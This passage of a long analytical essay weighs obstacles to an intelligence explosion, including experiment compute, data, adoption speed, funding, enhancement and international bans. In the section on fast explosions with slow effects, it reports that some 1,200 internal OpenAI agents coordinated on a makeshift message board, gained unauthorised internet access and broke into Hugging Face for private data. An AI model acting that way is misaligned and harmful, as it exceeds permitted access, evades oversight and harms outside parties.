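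Much therefore depends on how well small experiments can replace large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run 1,000 times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, smaller experiments help cause an explosion only if AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from them, because a fixed saving would benefit human researchers just as much.

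Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter by experiment. A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers.

### Data, leftover tasks and experience

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. Human experts may also struggle to demonstrate skills that no human has. AI companies have partly made up for these limits with reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. This method suits much of AI research, where an agent can change a training procedure, run it and measure the result, but it is less suited to biology, where feedback can be slow, noisy and expensive.

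*State of play of AI progress*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, is more sceptical. The systems that have beaten people by the widest margins each learned within a single domain, as AlphaGo did with the board game Go. Real research and engineering are much messier, and it is harder to tell what counts as an improvement. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress.

Tasks that AI can't do could also slow self-improvement. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, so the whole process is only ten times as fast. In general, if a share s of the original time remains, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s.

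An explosion would still be possible if a tenth of the work could not be automated, because progress could speed up tenfold, compressing a year of it into five weeks, but not if half the work could not be automated, because progress could then only double in speed. For progress to keep accelerating, the share that can't be automated has to keep shrinking. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found in a 2026 paper, cited by Chan and colleagues, that automation could in principle trigger an explosion despite such bottlenecks if it advanced fast enough in both software and hardware research. There are no good data on which tasks will be automated last or how much they would slow the rest. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

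Jeff Hawkins thought an intelligence explosion would never happen because gaining experience takes time. lukeprog replied that a machine spread across the internet could learn from billions of copies of itself at once. A reader gave the example of an AI doctor that gained experience far faster than any human doctor by seeing every patient in a country.

Copies help when there are many short lessons to learn, but much less when there is a single long one, such as waiting five years to see whether a treatment prevents a disease. Loosemore and Goertzel made this point by saying that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, though they also thought a clever enough experimenter might find a quicker test.

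Hawkins was right that training takes time, but today's largest models take only months to train, and AI researchers can learn many lessons within hours or days. The time needed to gain experience is therefore more likely to limit which fields an intelligence explosion reaches than to stop it from starting. AI might become far better than people at improving AI while medical progress still depended on clinical trials.

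### Thorstad's case against a singularity

Thorstad mainly argues that people who expect a singularity have not justified such a strong claim. The claim is that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even exponential growth may be too slow for this. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, but 20 years if intelligence doubles every two years.

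One reason self-improvement might fade is that good ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law grew 18-fold.

However, r already accounts for diminishing returns, and Moore's law shows that they can be severe without pushing r below 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. The figure for labour alone would be lower, because the effort included equipment as well as people. Chips are also approaching physical limits. But falling research productivity alone does not show that a feedback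 loop would fade.

In the discussion of a summary of the paper by Harris, one commenter made a similar point, arguing that standard economic models predict accelerating growth despite strong diminishing returns if AI can do most useful work and the extra output pays for more AI. The reply was that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, only a reason to ask for a strong argument. That is fair. The estimates of r are the right sort of evidence, but their range is too wide to meet Thorstad's standard.

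Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear increases in Elo ratings, which measure playing strength.

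Ord's paper has a good answer to the point about games. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Because the same progress is linear or exponential depending on the scale, neither description shows whether AI research would accelerate. It is more useful to measure how long each improvement takes to find.

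Thorstad's warning about extending curves is harder to dismiss. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and forecasters expect it to level off. But it was only 1.6 billion in 1900, and the growth before the slowdown changed the world. AI progress could likewise level off well short of a singularity and still compress decades of advances into a few years.

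### Brakes that could last a century

Most of these obstacles would delay an intelligence explosion by months or years. A long training run ends, and developers can automate a difficult task or find another source of data. Several such delays could add up to a decade or more, especially if each problem was discovered only after the previous one was solved, but they would not plausibly add up to 150 years.

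Running out of possible software improvements would be a more permanent obstacle. Eventually r must fall below 1, because no software can exceed the physical limits of its hardware. If today's software were already close to the best possible, feedback from software alone would fade almost at once. That would be a reason to think an explosion will never happen, or won't happen without much better hardware, rather than a reason to think it will begin after 2161.

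Efficiency probably has more room to improve than that. In the training example from the hardware section, an AI at the level of the best humans needs about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Closing that gap would take nearly 17 doublings of efficiency, while the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated takes fewer than nine.

Limited computing power for experiments is the constraint most likely to last. In the strictest case, labour cannot replace computing power at all. Software then improves in the long run at r times the growth rate of computing power for experiments, however many AI researchers are added. If r is 1.4 and that computing power grows by 10% a year, software efficiency improves by about 14% a year, compared with more than sixfold a year recently.

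Progress could stay that slow for as long as chips remained scarce. But AI that could do all of AI research could probably also do much of the research on chips and help plan the factories. A chip shortage could slow progress for a century only if AI failed to speed up the supply of chips throughout that time.

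## Society: how long adoption and adaptation take

Faster AI research would not by itself make hospitals, courts or factories change faster. Powerful technologies have usually taken decades to spread, because firms have to reorganise, workers have to learn new habits and governments have to rewrite laws. If an intelligence explosion had to wait for these changes, it could be a long way off.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will have profound effects, but over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

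### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a talk on their essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Application in products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable in real conditions |
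| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning to use the product well |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changing organisations, laws and social norms |

Turning a method into a product takes longest where mistakes can cause serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better software could handle harder roads and collect better data. The process took them more than two decades because safety limited how much driving they could add in each round.

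Medicine has the same problem. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which doctors prescribe once they suspect sepsis.

The later stages depend on people's habits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Companies can now release a new ability to everyone at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought this had sped up diffusion only slightly. Institutions can be slower to change than individuals. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

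Sufficiently capable AI might learn a job as a new employee does, leaving firms little to redesign. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge in organisations is unwritten, so AI would have to learn it separately in each sector and sometimes in each firm. But new employees usually pick up such knowledge within a year or two. If better AI could too, progress at the first stage would shorten the later ones. It would do less to shorten delays from regulation and legal liability, which don't depend on how capable the AI is.

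### Electricity and other precedents

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity had little visible effect on productivity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners who bought motors gained little at first. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people.

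In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published a study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies sooner.

These delays are long, but much shorter than 150 years. If AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, its large productivity gains would arrive around 2062, a century before the 150 years run out. The 45-year average also includes many countries that adopted technologies long after the leaders did, whereas an intelligence explosion could start in a single country.

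### Adoption and productivity so far

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises its earlier results, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts newer ones by firm size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures than the Census Bureau's, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which counts firms that pay for an AI product, also reports higher figures.

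| Source | Date | What counts as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | September 2023 | Producing goods or services with AI in the past two weeks | 3.7% |
| Census | Late 2025 | Same | About 10% |
| Census, broader question | From November 2025 | Any business function | About 18% |
| Census, firms with 250 or more staff | October 2026 | Any business function | 40.7% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Early 2026 | Actively using AI | 69% |
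| St. Louis Fed | September 2026 | Paying for AI | More than half |

The St. Louis Fed's figure appears to come from Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses. Ramp's customers may adopt new software sooner than other firms.

Most of this use is shallow. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the winter of 2025–26, Census found that 95.7% of businesses reported no change in employment because of AI, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had mainly bought subscriptions.

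Young workers may be an exception. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study in which employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

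Recent growth in US productivity may not reflect a technology boom. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that grew by just 0.07%. That measure removes the effect of firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effect on productivity to be small so far. They thought the recent improvement probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI.

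So far, AI has affected the US economy mainly through companies' spending on building it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the economy would have done without the data center boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra investment had reached 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumed that three-quarters of it went on imports, so it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the stock market boom brought the total to 0.6%. Neither estimate includes any benefit from using AI. Furman thought such benefits were beginning to appear but called the signs "debatable and not large".

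In July, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), that US productivity growth might rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not the 10% some people in Silicon Valley imagine. He said that perhaps a tenth of firms had already made large gains, but most had not yet used AI on a large scale, and some had become less productive because they had hired people to work out what to do with it. Factories went through something similar when they adopted electric motors, so the small gains of 2026 are weak evidence that AI's eventual effect will be small.

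### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues wanted to separate the question of how capable AI will become from the question of what capable AI would do to the economy, which economic forecasts usually mix together. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of invited experts completed it, though the researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for some of the differences between those who replied and those who didn't.

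Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030, and then forecast the US economy in each case:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of research in months or even days.

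AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

The economists' median forecast for GDP growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% if AI progress was rapid. The AI specialists' forecasts were 3.0% and 5.3%. The economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 59.2% by 2050 if progress was slow, or 55.0% if it was rapid. The gap between those two scenarios is around 10 million jobs. The economists were much less certain about the rapid case. Their ranges for the late 2040s, pooled by Karger and colleagues, implied a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% a year.

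Economists most often attributed modest growth to slow and uneven diffusion, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. The rapid scenario in their survey included automated research that takes months instead of years, which is close to an intelligence explosion. Respondents only had to pick the scenario that matched best overall, so those who chose the rapid one did not necessarily expect that detail. Still, these economists gave a 14% chance to something like an explosion by 2030 and expected it to produce slower growth than the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, about 4.1% a year. Their growth forecasts are therefore poor evidence that an explosion would start late.

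### AI companies as their own customers

An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without first persuading customers to adopt it. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. This research is mostly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and the companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Automating it would also give a company a large advantage over its rivals.

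AI use has already grown faster within Anthropic than across American businesses. Over 16 months, Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. The share of American businesses using AI took about two years to rise from 3.7% to 10%, according to the original Census question, which counted a firm as a user however little it used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for decades of delay is about products, adoption and adaptation. They wrote that it would apply "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". The argument could therefore be correct without ruling out an intelligence explosion, which only requires AI research to speed up.

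Narayanan and Kapoor have separate reasons for doubting that an explosion is close. They expect automation's role in AI research to grow gradually, and they think AI researchers have a poor record of exploring unfashionable ideas. In August 2026, they published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. These claims are about the software stage, and a few years of progress could overturn them. In a footnote to their guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

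### What AI companies need from everyone else

Slow adoption could still delay an explosion by cutting off funding. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion and that the American buildout will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together increased their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, more than the cash the companies' operations would generate. They have therefore turned to leases, joint ventures and private lenders.

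Those lenders need to believe that customers will eventually pay. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on the newsletter Technologik, argues that one of the main ways to justify spending on the most advanced AI is wide deployment, which has to get past court cases, regulation and old computer systems.

A rough calculation shows how funding for AI could run short. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years. A gain of that size across the US economy would be worth about $470 billion a year. Furman puts current American spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year. Even if AI companies captured the entire gain, it would cover little more than half of that spending.

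This comparison is too harsh in some ways, because the data centers also serve consumers and foreign customers, and investors are paying for benefits they expect well beyond three years. But investors can change their minds quickly. Feng reports that seven of the largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion of market value on 23 July 2026, the day Alphabet and Tesla reported negative free cash flow.

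Suppose that investors do lose patience, and that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 100 times as much computing power as a developer can now afford. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total has recently, the wait would be about four years. If the developer's budget stayed flat and the price-performance of chips improved by 27% a year, it would be

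$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1.27} \approx 19 \text{ years.}$$

If the budget fell to a tenth of its present size and never recovered, the wait would be about 29 years. Better algorithms would shorten it, while physical limits on chips could lengthen it. A bad enough slump could therefore move an explosion from the 2030s to the 2050s. A slump could cause a delay of 150 years only if investors stayed away for generations from a technology that was already useful and getting cheaper.

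AI companies could also earn a great deal before most firms change how they work. Carollo and colleagues found that the companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast, even though most firms used AI lightly or not at all. A few heavy users, such as software companies, might pay for much of the research.

Chips and electricity depend partly on the same funding, but developers also need sites for data centers. Towns can refuse a data center no matter how much its owner is willing to pay. Such refusals would slow the growth of computing power more than they would slow research that uses chips already installed.

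A company needs much less permission to use AI internally. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what to report. They warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. People who are slow to accept AI at work or in hospitals would not delay such a company unless their governments restricted it.

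### A fast explosion with slow effects

An explosion inside a few companies might not change most people's lives quickly. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people at nearly everything may not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, suppliers have to learn to make specialised materials, and new products must comply with regulations. New drugs, for example, would still need clinical trials.

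Some effects of AI don't depend on adoption. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

They also describe an incident at OpenAI involving about 1,200 agents that the company used internally. The agents had instructions to complete cybersecurity tests separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Hugging Face had not adopted those agents. Slow adoption delays benefits that people have to choose, buy or approve, but it gives much less protection against this kind of harm.

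The evidence on diffusion therefore supports a claim about the effects of an explosion, which is not the claim the anonymous author made in 2011. If firms and institutions took as long to adapt to AI as they did to electricity, someone could reasonably expect an explosion in the 2030s and most of its economic benefits in the 2070s. For those benefits to take 150 years, AI would have to take more than three times as long to spread as electricity did.

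Slow adaptation could delay the explosion itself for much longer if people insisted on being ready before they let it start. The delay would then depend on how ready they wanted to be and how long governments could enforce the wait.

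## Deliberate delay: bans, slower development and human enhancement first

The anonymous author of 2011 expected people to insist on being ready before an intelligence explosion began. The comments on lukeprog's page give reasons that fit together roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent machine is safe only if it has a full set of human values.
2. The only workable proposal for giving it those values is coherent extrapolated volition.
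3. Present-day programmers are too fallible to carry out that proposal safely.
4. Once the prospect of an explosion becomes mainstream, most people will see this and stop anyone who tries.
5. So it may be best to suppress the research and raise human intelligence gradually instead.

The author admitted in a later comment to being more ambivalent about the last of these than the first comment had shown. The fourth step is the forecast, which depends on what people come to believe about safety, so it could come true even if the first three steps were wrong.

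### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was.

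The proposal is for an AI to predict what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. A strong, consistent wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

According to Yudkowsky, a volition can be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or be so far from what people now think that nobody could explain it to them ("distance"). To allow for these difficulties, the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the result was too chaotic, the AI would ask a programmer or shut itself down. Someone acting as a "last judge" could also look at the outcome and veto it.

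The anonymous author did not trust programmers to turn phrases like "thinking faster" into working code, and compared the last judge to a sticking plaster on a gaping wound. If the machine shut itself down or the judge refused the outcome, someone would have to decide whether to try again, and what to do if that failed too. Some supporters hoped that a slightly wrong first version would correct itself, which the author thought possible but not nearly likely enough. A version based on a small, widely admired group of people seemed a little better, because researchers could study and prepare those people first.

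The second step of the argument has held up least well, because AI companies train their models with examples, feedback and written principles, and none of them relies on coherent extrapolated volition. The first step is also open to doubt. In another LessWrong discussion that year, a commenter described a system that solves mathematical problems extremely well and has no goals in the outside world. Such a system might help cure diseases without having any human values.

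The general worry does not depend on those details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes detailed forecasts about AI, is much less confident. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Someone who shares these doubts can replace "coherent extrapolated volition" with "current alignment methods" and keep the rest of the argument.

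### Leaks, defectors and optimists

The anonymous author also denied that an explosion must happen eventually just because it is possible. People have the means to cause a nuclear catastrophe, but nobody concludes from this that they can't keep preventing one.

A commenter called falenas108 thought the comparison failed because a nuclear attack needs the approval of a country's leaders, while somebody only has to leak or steal an AI's code. The commenter added that no major online institution was safe from hackers. The author replied that this was a reason to ban all of the research, even if licensed, so that there would be no code to steal.

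Another commenter, drethelin, doubted that anyone could enforce such a ban. Secret AI work would be mostly code, which is much harder to track than hardware, and a state that broke the ban could gain a great deal. Sanctions would not be enough to stop a country like North Korea. The author asked what such a country would hope to gain if it understood the danger, since an explosion would make the interests of any one state irrelevant. The author was more worried about people who sincerely believed they could proceed safely. A third commenter, orthonormal, argued that sooner or later an optimist would go ahead unless someone made an indisputable case for pessimism and spread it widely. The author expected pessimism to become the default without much help, and governments to restrain the optimists by force.

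drethelin was wrong about the hardware, at least so far. Training a leading model takes a huge data center, which is about as easy to hide as a steelworks. falenas108's point is stronger now than in 2011, because anyone who steals a trained model also gets the benefit of the training run without paying for it. Amodei gave better protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as one of the two main reasons for delaying Anthropic's next one.

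orthonormal's question remains the hardest for the author. A ban has to persuade or restrain the most optimistic group that has the means to break it, and the people who run AI companies are among the likeliest to think that they can manage the risks.

### Raising human intelligence first

The enhancement part of the plan came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on LessWrong. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), Dai argued that there must be some level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence. To Dai, humans seemed at best barely clever enough to build an unsafe one, and it would be surprising if both tasks needed exactly the same ability. Dai therefore suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay all significant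 work on AI until they had grown up.

A reader replied that people seem barely clever enough for most new things when they first become possible. Another pointed out that knowledge accumulates, so a later generation can build what an earlier one could not, even if it is no cleverer. These are good objections to breeding geniuses but not to delay, because accumulating knowledge also takes time.

Yudkowsky (2008) had already argued against waiting for enhancement, in a chapter that Dai quoted. He compared enhancing a human brain to inflating a bird to the size of an airliner, and creating AI to building a Boeing 747. If AI is much harder than enhancement, waiting is harmless but unnecessary, because enhanced people will arrive first anyway. If AI is easier, somebody less careful will build it in the meantime, and "the wait could be fatal". Waiting helps only in the small range between these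 cases. He also warned that enhancement had serious safety problems of its own.

Dai answered that this treats AI as a single task. If an unsafe AI is about as hard to build as an enhanced human, and a safe AI is much harder, then people who try to build a safe one will probably lose the race. They may also make things worse by leaking ideas, provoking rivals or accidentally building an unsafe one. The anonymous author added that Yudkowsky had considered a few careful researchers choosing not to work on AI, which is very different from a world that treats unsupervised AI work as a terrible crime. This correction is fair, but it makes the whole strategy depend on the ban.

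It also depends on what the enhanced people would do. Dai expected them to see the danger more clearly and to be less tempted to skip safety work. One reader said that getting them to reduce the risk would itself be an alignment problem, since they might decide to speed up AI. But Dai also assumed that the risk of building an unsafe AI by accident rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, because people of low ability can't build one and brilliant people know how to avoid the mistake. If the risk is still rising at the level of today's researchers, making people slightly smarter would make an accident more likely.

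The idea still has supporters. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) profiles Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years working on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He came to think that neither he nor anyone else alive is smart enough to solve the problem.

### Six generations

At about 25 years per generation, 150 years allows for six generations. The anonymous author liked enhancement partly because people could make the changes as slowly as they wanted, so it is natural to read the plan as six rounds of gentle improvement.

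Embryo selection is the simplest method. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose the one with the highest predicted score. The expected gain is

$$\text{gain} = m_n \times s$$

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among the embryos, and $m_n$ is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos is expected to be above the average. For ten embryos, $m_n$ is about 1.54.

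Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that s was 7.5 IQ points, which requires a genetic predictor far better than any that existed then. On that assumption, choosing the best of two embryos would raise IQ by about 4 points on average, the best of ten by 11.5, and the best of a hundred by 19. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues found a gain of only about 2.5 points with the predictors available at the time. In 2024, The Guardian reported that Heliospect, an American company, was telling customers to expect a gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos.

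The table applies these three estimates to six generations. It assumes that the spread of IQs around the average stays the same and that selected people have children only with each other, since having children with anyone else would dilute the gains.

| Average gain per generation | Gain after six generations | Share of people with an IQ of 180 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 1 in 21 million |
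| 2.5 points (Karavani and colleagues) | 15 points | 1 in 140,000 |
| 6 points (Heliospect) | 36 points | 1 in 600 |
| 11.5 points (Shulman and Bostrom) | up to 69 points | up to 1 in 4 |

IQ tests can't reliably measure an IQ of 180, so the last column is only a rough guide. But it shows why someone might think waiting 150 years would be worthwhile.

It also shows that one round of weak selection would achieve little. With a gain of six IQ points, about one child in 2.5 million would reach 180, so a million such births would probably not produce one. The same bell curve implies that about 400 people alive today are already at that level, and recruiting them would be quicker.

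Laboratory-made eggs and sperm could greatly shorten the process. Shulman and Bostrom describe selecting the best embryos, turning their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combining these to make new embryos, and selecting again. Each round might take six months or less, because nobody has to grow up in between. They estimate that choosing one embryo in ten would add up to 65 IQ points over five rounds and up to 130 over ten, though diminishing returns would make the real gains lower. Five rounds at six months each would take two and a half years, and the resulting children would then need about 25 years to become researchers.

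In 2012, biologists bred healthy mice from eggs made from stem cells, but human cells have proved much more difficult. Nobody knows whether embryos would stay healthy through many rounds in a laboratory, and finding out would take years of testing. If the method took another 30 years to develop, the first generation of enhanced adults might arrive about 60 years from now.

Enhancement is therefore a poor fit for a 150-year delay. If laboratory cycles work, it needs well under 75 years, and if they don't, the gains come so slowly that smarter people are unlikely to end the wait. Dai considered horizons of at most 100 years, reasoning that enhancement or brain emulation would probably lead to a singularity by then even without a special effort. A commenter preferred 150 years, to allow for setbacks. Both were estimating how soon these methods might cause an explosion, but the anonymous author's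 claim requires the wait to outlast both estimates.

### What a ban would have to survive

The anonymous author's timetable therefore depends mostly on a ban. To last 150 years, the ban would have to stay in force through about 38 American presidential elections. It would also have to cover every country that can train a leading model, including any that gain the ability during that time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a detailed treaty, with no fixed end date, to delay superintelligence until people know how to develop it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Its drafters accept that it would give up some of AI's benefits, cost industry a lot of money, surrender America's lead and create some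 openings for authoritarian government, but they think racing ahead would be worse.

Governments could probably verify limits on large data centers. The 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* discusses a plan for the United States and China to check each other's AI projects. According to a summary of the interview, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare to inspectors. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and inspection would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

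Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how inspectors might find 98.5% of existing chips and move them to sites they can watch. If they missed 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the hidden chips would equal about 300,000 H100s. In the hardware section's example, training an AI at the level of the best humans used 16 million H100s for three months. The hidden chips would need about 13 years to do the same work, and many would wear out before then.

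This protection weakens as software improves. In that example, the AI needs 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. If researchers closed that gap, 160 H100s could do the training in three months, and the run would also come down to the draft treaty's cap. The table shows how long closing the gap would take at different rates of progress.

| Computation needed for training halves every | Time until 160 H100s are enough |
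|---|---|
| 4.5 months (the recent pace) | 6 years |
| 2 years | 33 years |
| 5 years | 83 years |
| 9 years | 150 years |

Software may never learn as efficiently as a brain does, and a ban would slow improvements by taking away most of the computing power for experiments. A small cluster would also make an explosion harder to start. By Epoch AI's central estimate of how many AI workers OpenAI's chips could run, 160 H100s would support around 650, so a secret project would have a workforce like that of a small AI company. But restricting large data centers wouldn't be enough to sustain a ban for 150 years. Governments would also have to suppress research into more efficient methods, which people can describe in a paper and test on ordinary computers, even as each generation of chips fit more computing power into less space.

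This is close to what the anonymous author proposed. It would require watching mathematicians and programmers as well as buildings, and it would have to continue long after the people who understood the original reasons had died.

### Nuclear weapons and edited babies

The nuclear record is encouraging in some ways. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made it normal for governments to let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants.

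The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built their first nuclear weapons after 1968, although South Africa later dismantled its weapons. At that rate of four countries in 58 years, a ban on superintelligence would be breached about ten times in 150 years, and one breach might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

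Attempts to break an AI ban might be rarer than this, because governments could agree to the ban before anyone had the technology. Or they might be more frequent, because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, makes money for its owners. Deterrence might also work less well. A government that uses a nuclear weapon can expect retaliation, while one that secretly starts an intelligence explosion might hope to win before anyone could respond. The anonymous author replied that no government would want to start an explosion it couldn't control, but that holds only if governments agree about whether they could control it.

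Editing human embryos is a closer parallel, since a small team of scientists can do it. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until people had settled the safety questions and broadly agreed that it was appropriate. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2020, Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none explicitly allowed it.

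Most scientists have respected the restriction even though no treaty backs it, partly because they have little to gain from breaking it. The technique is risky, and IVF clinics can already avoid many inherited diseases by choosing among embryos. Still, one scientist broke the restriction within three years. Society could cope with that failure because it affected only three children, who had no way to edit the next generation themselves.

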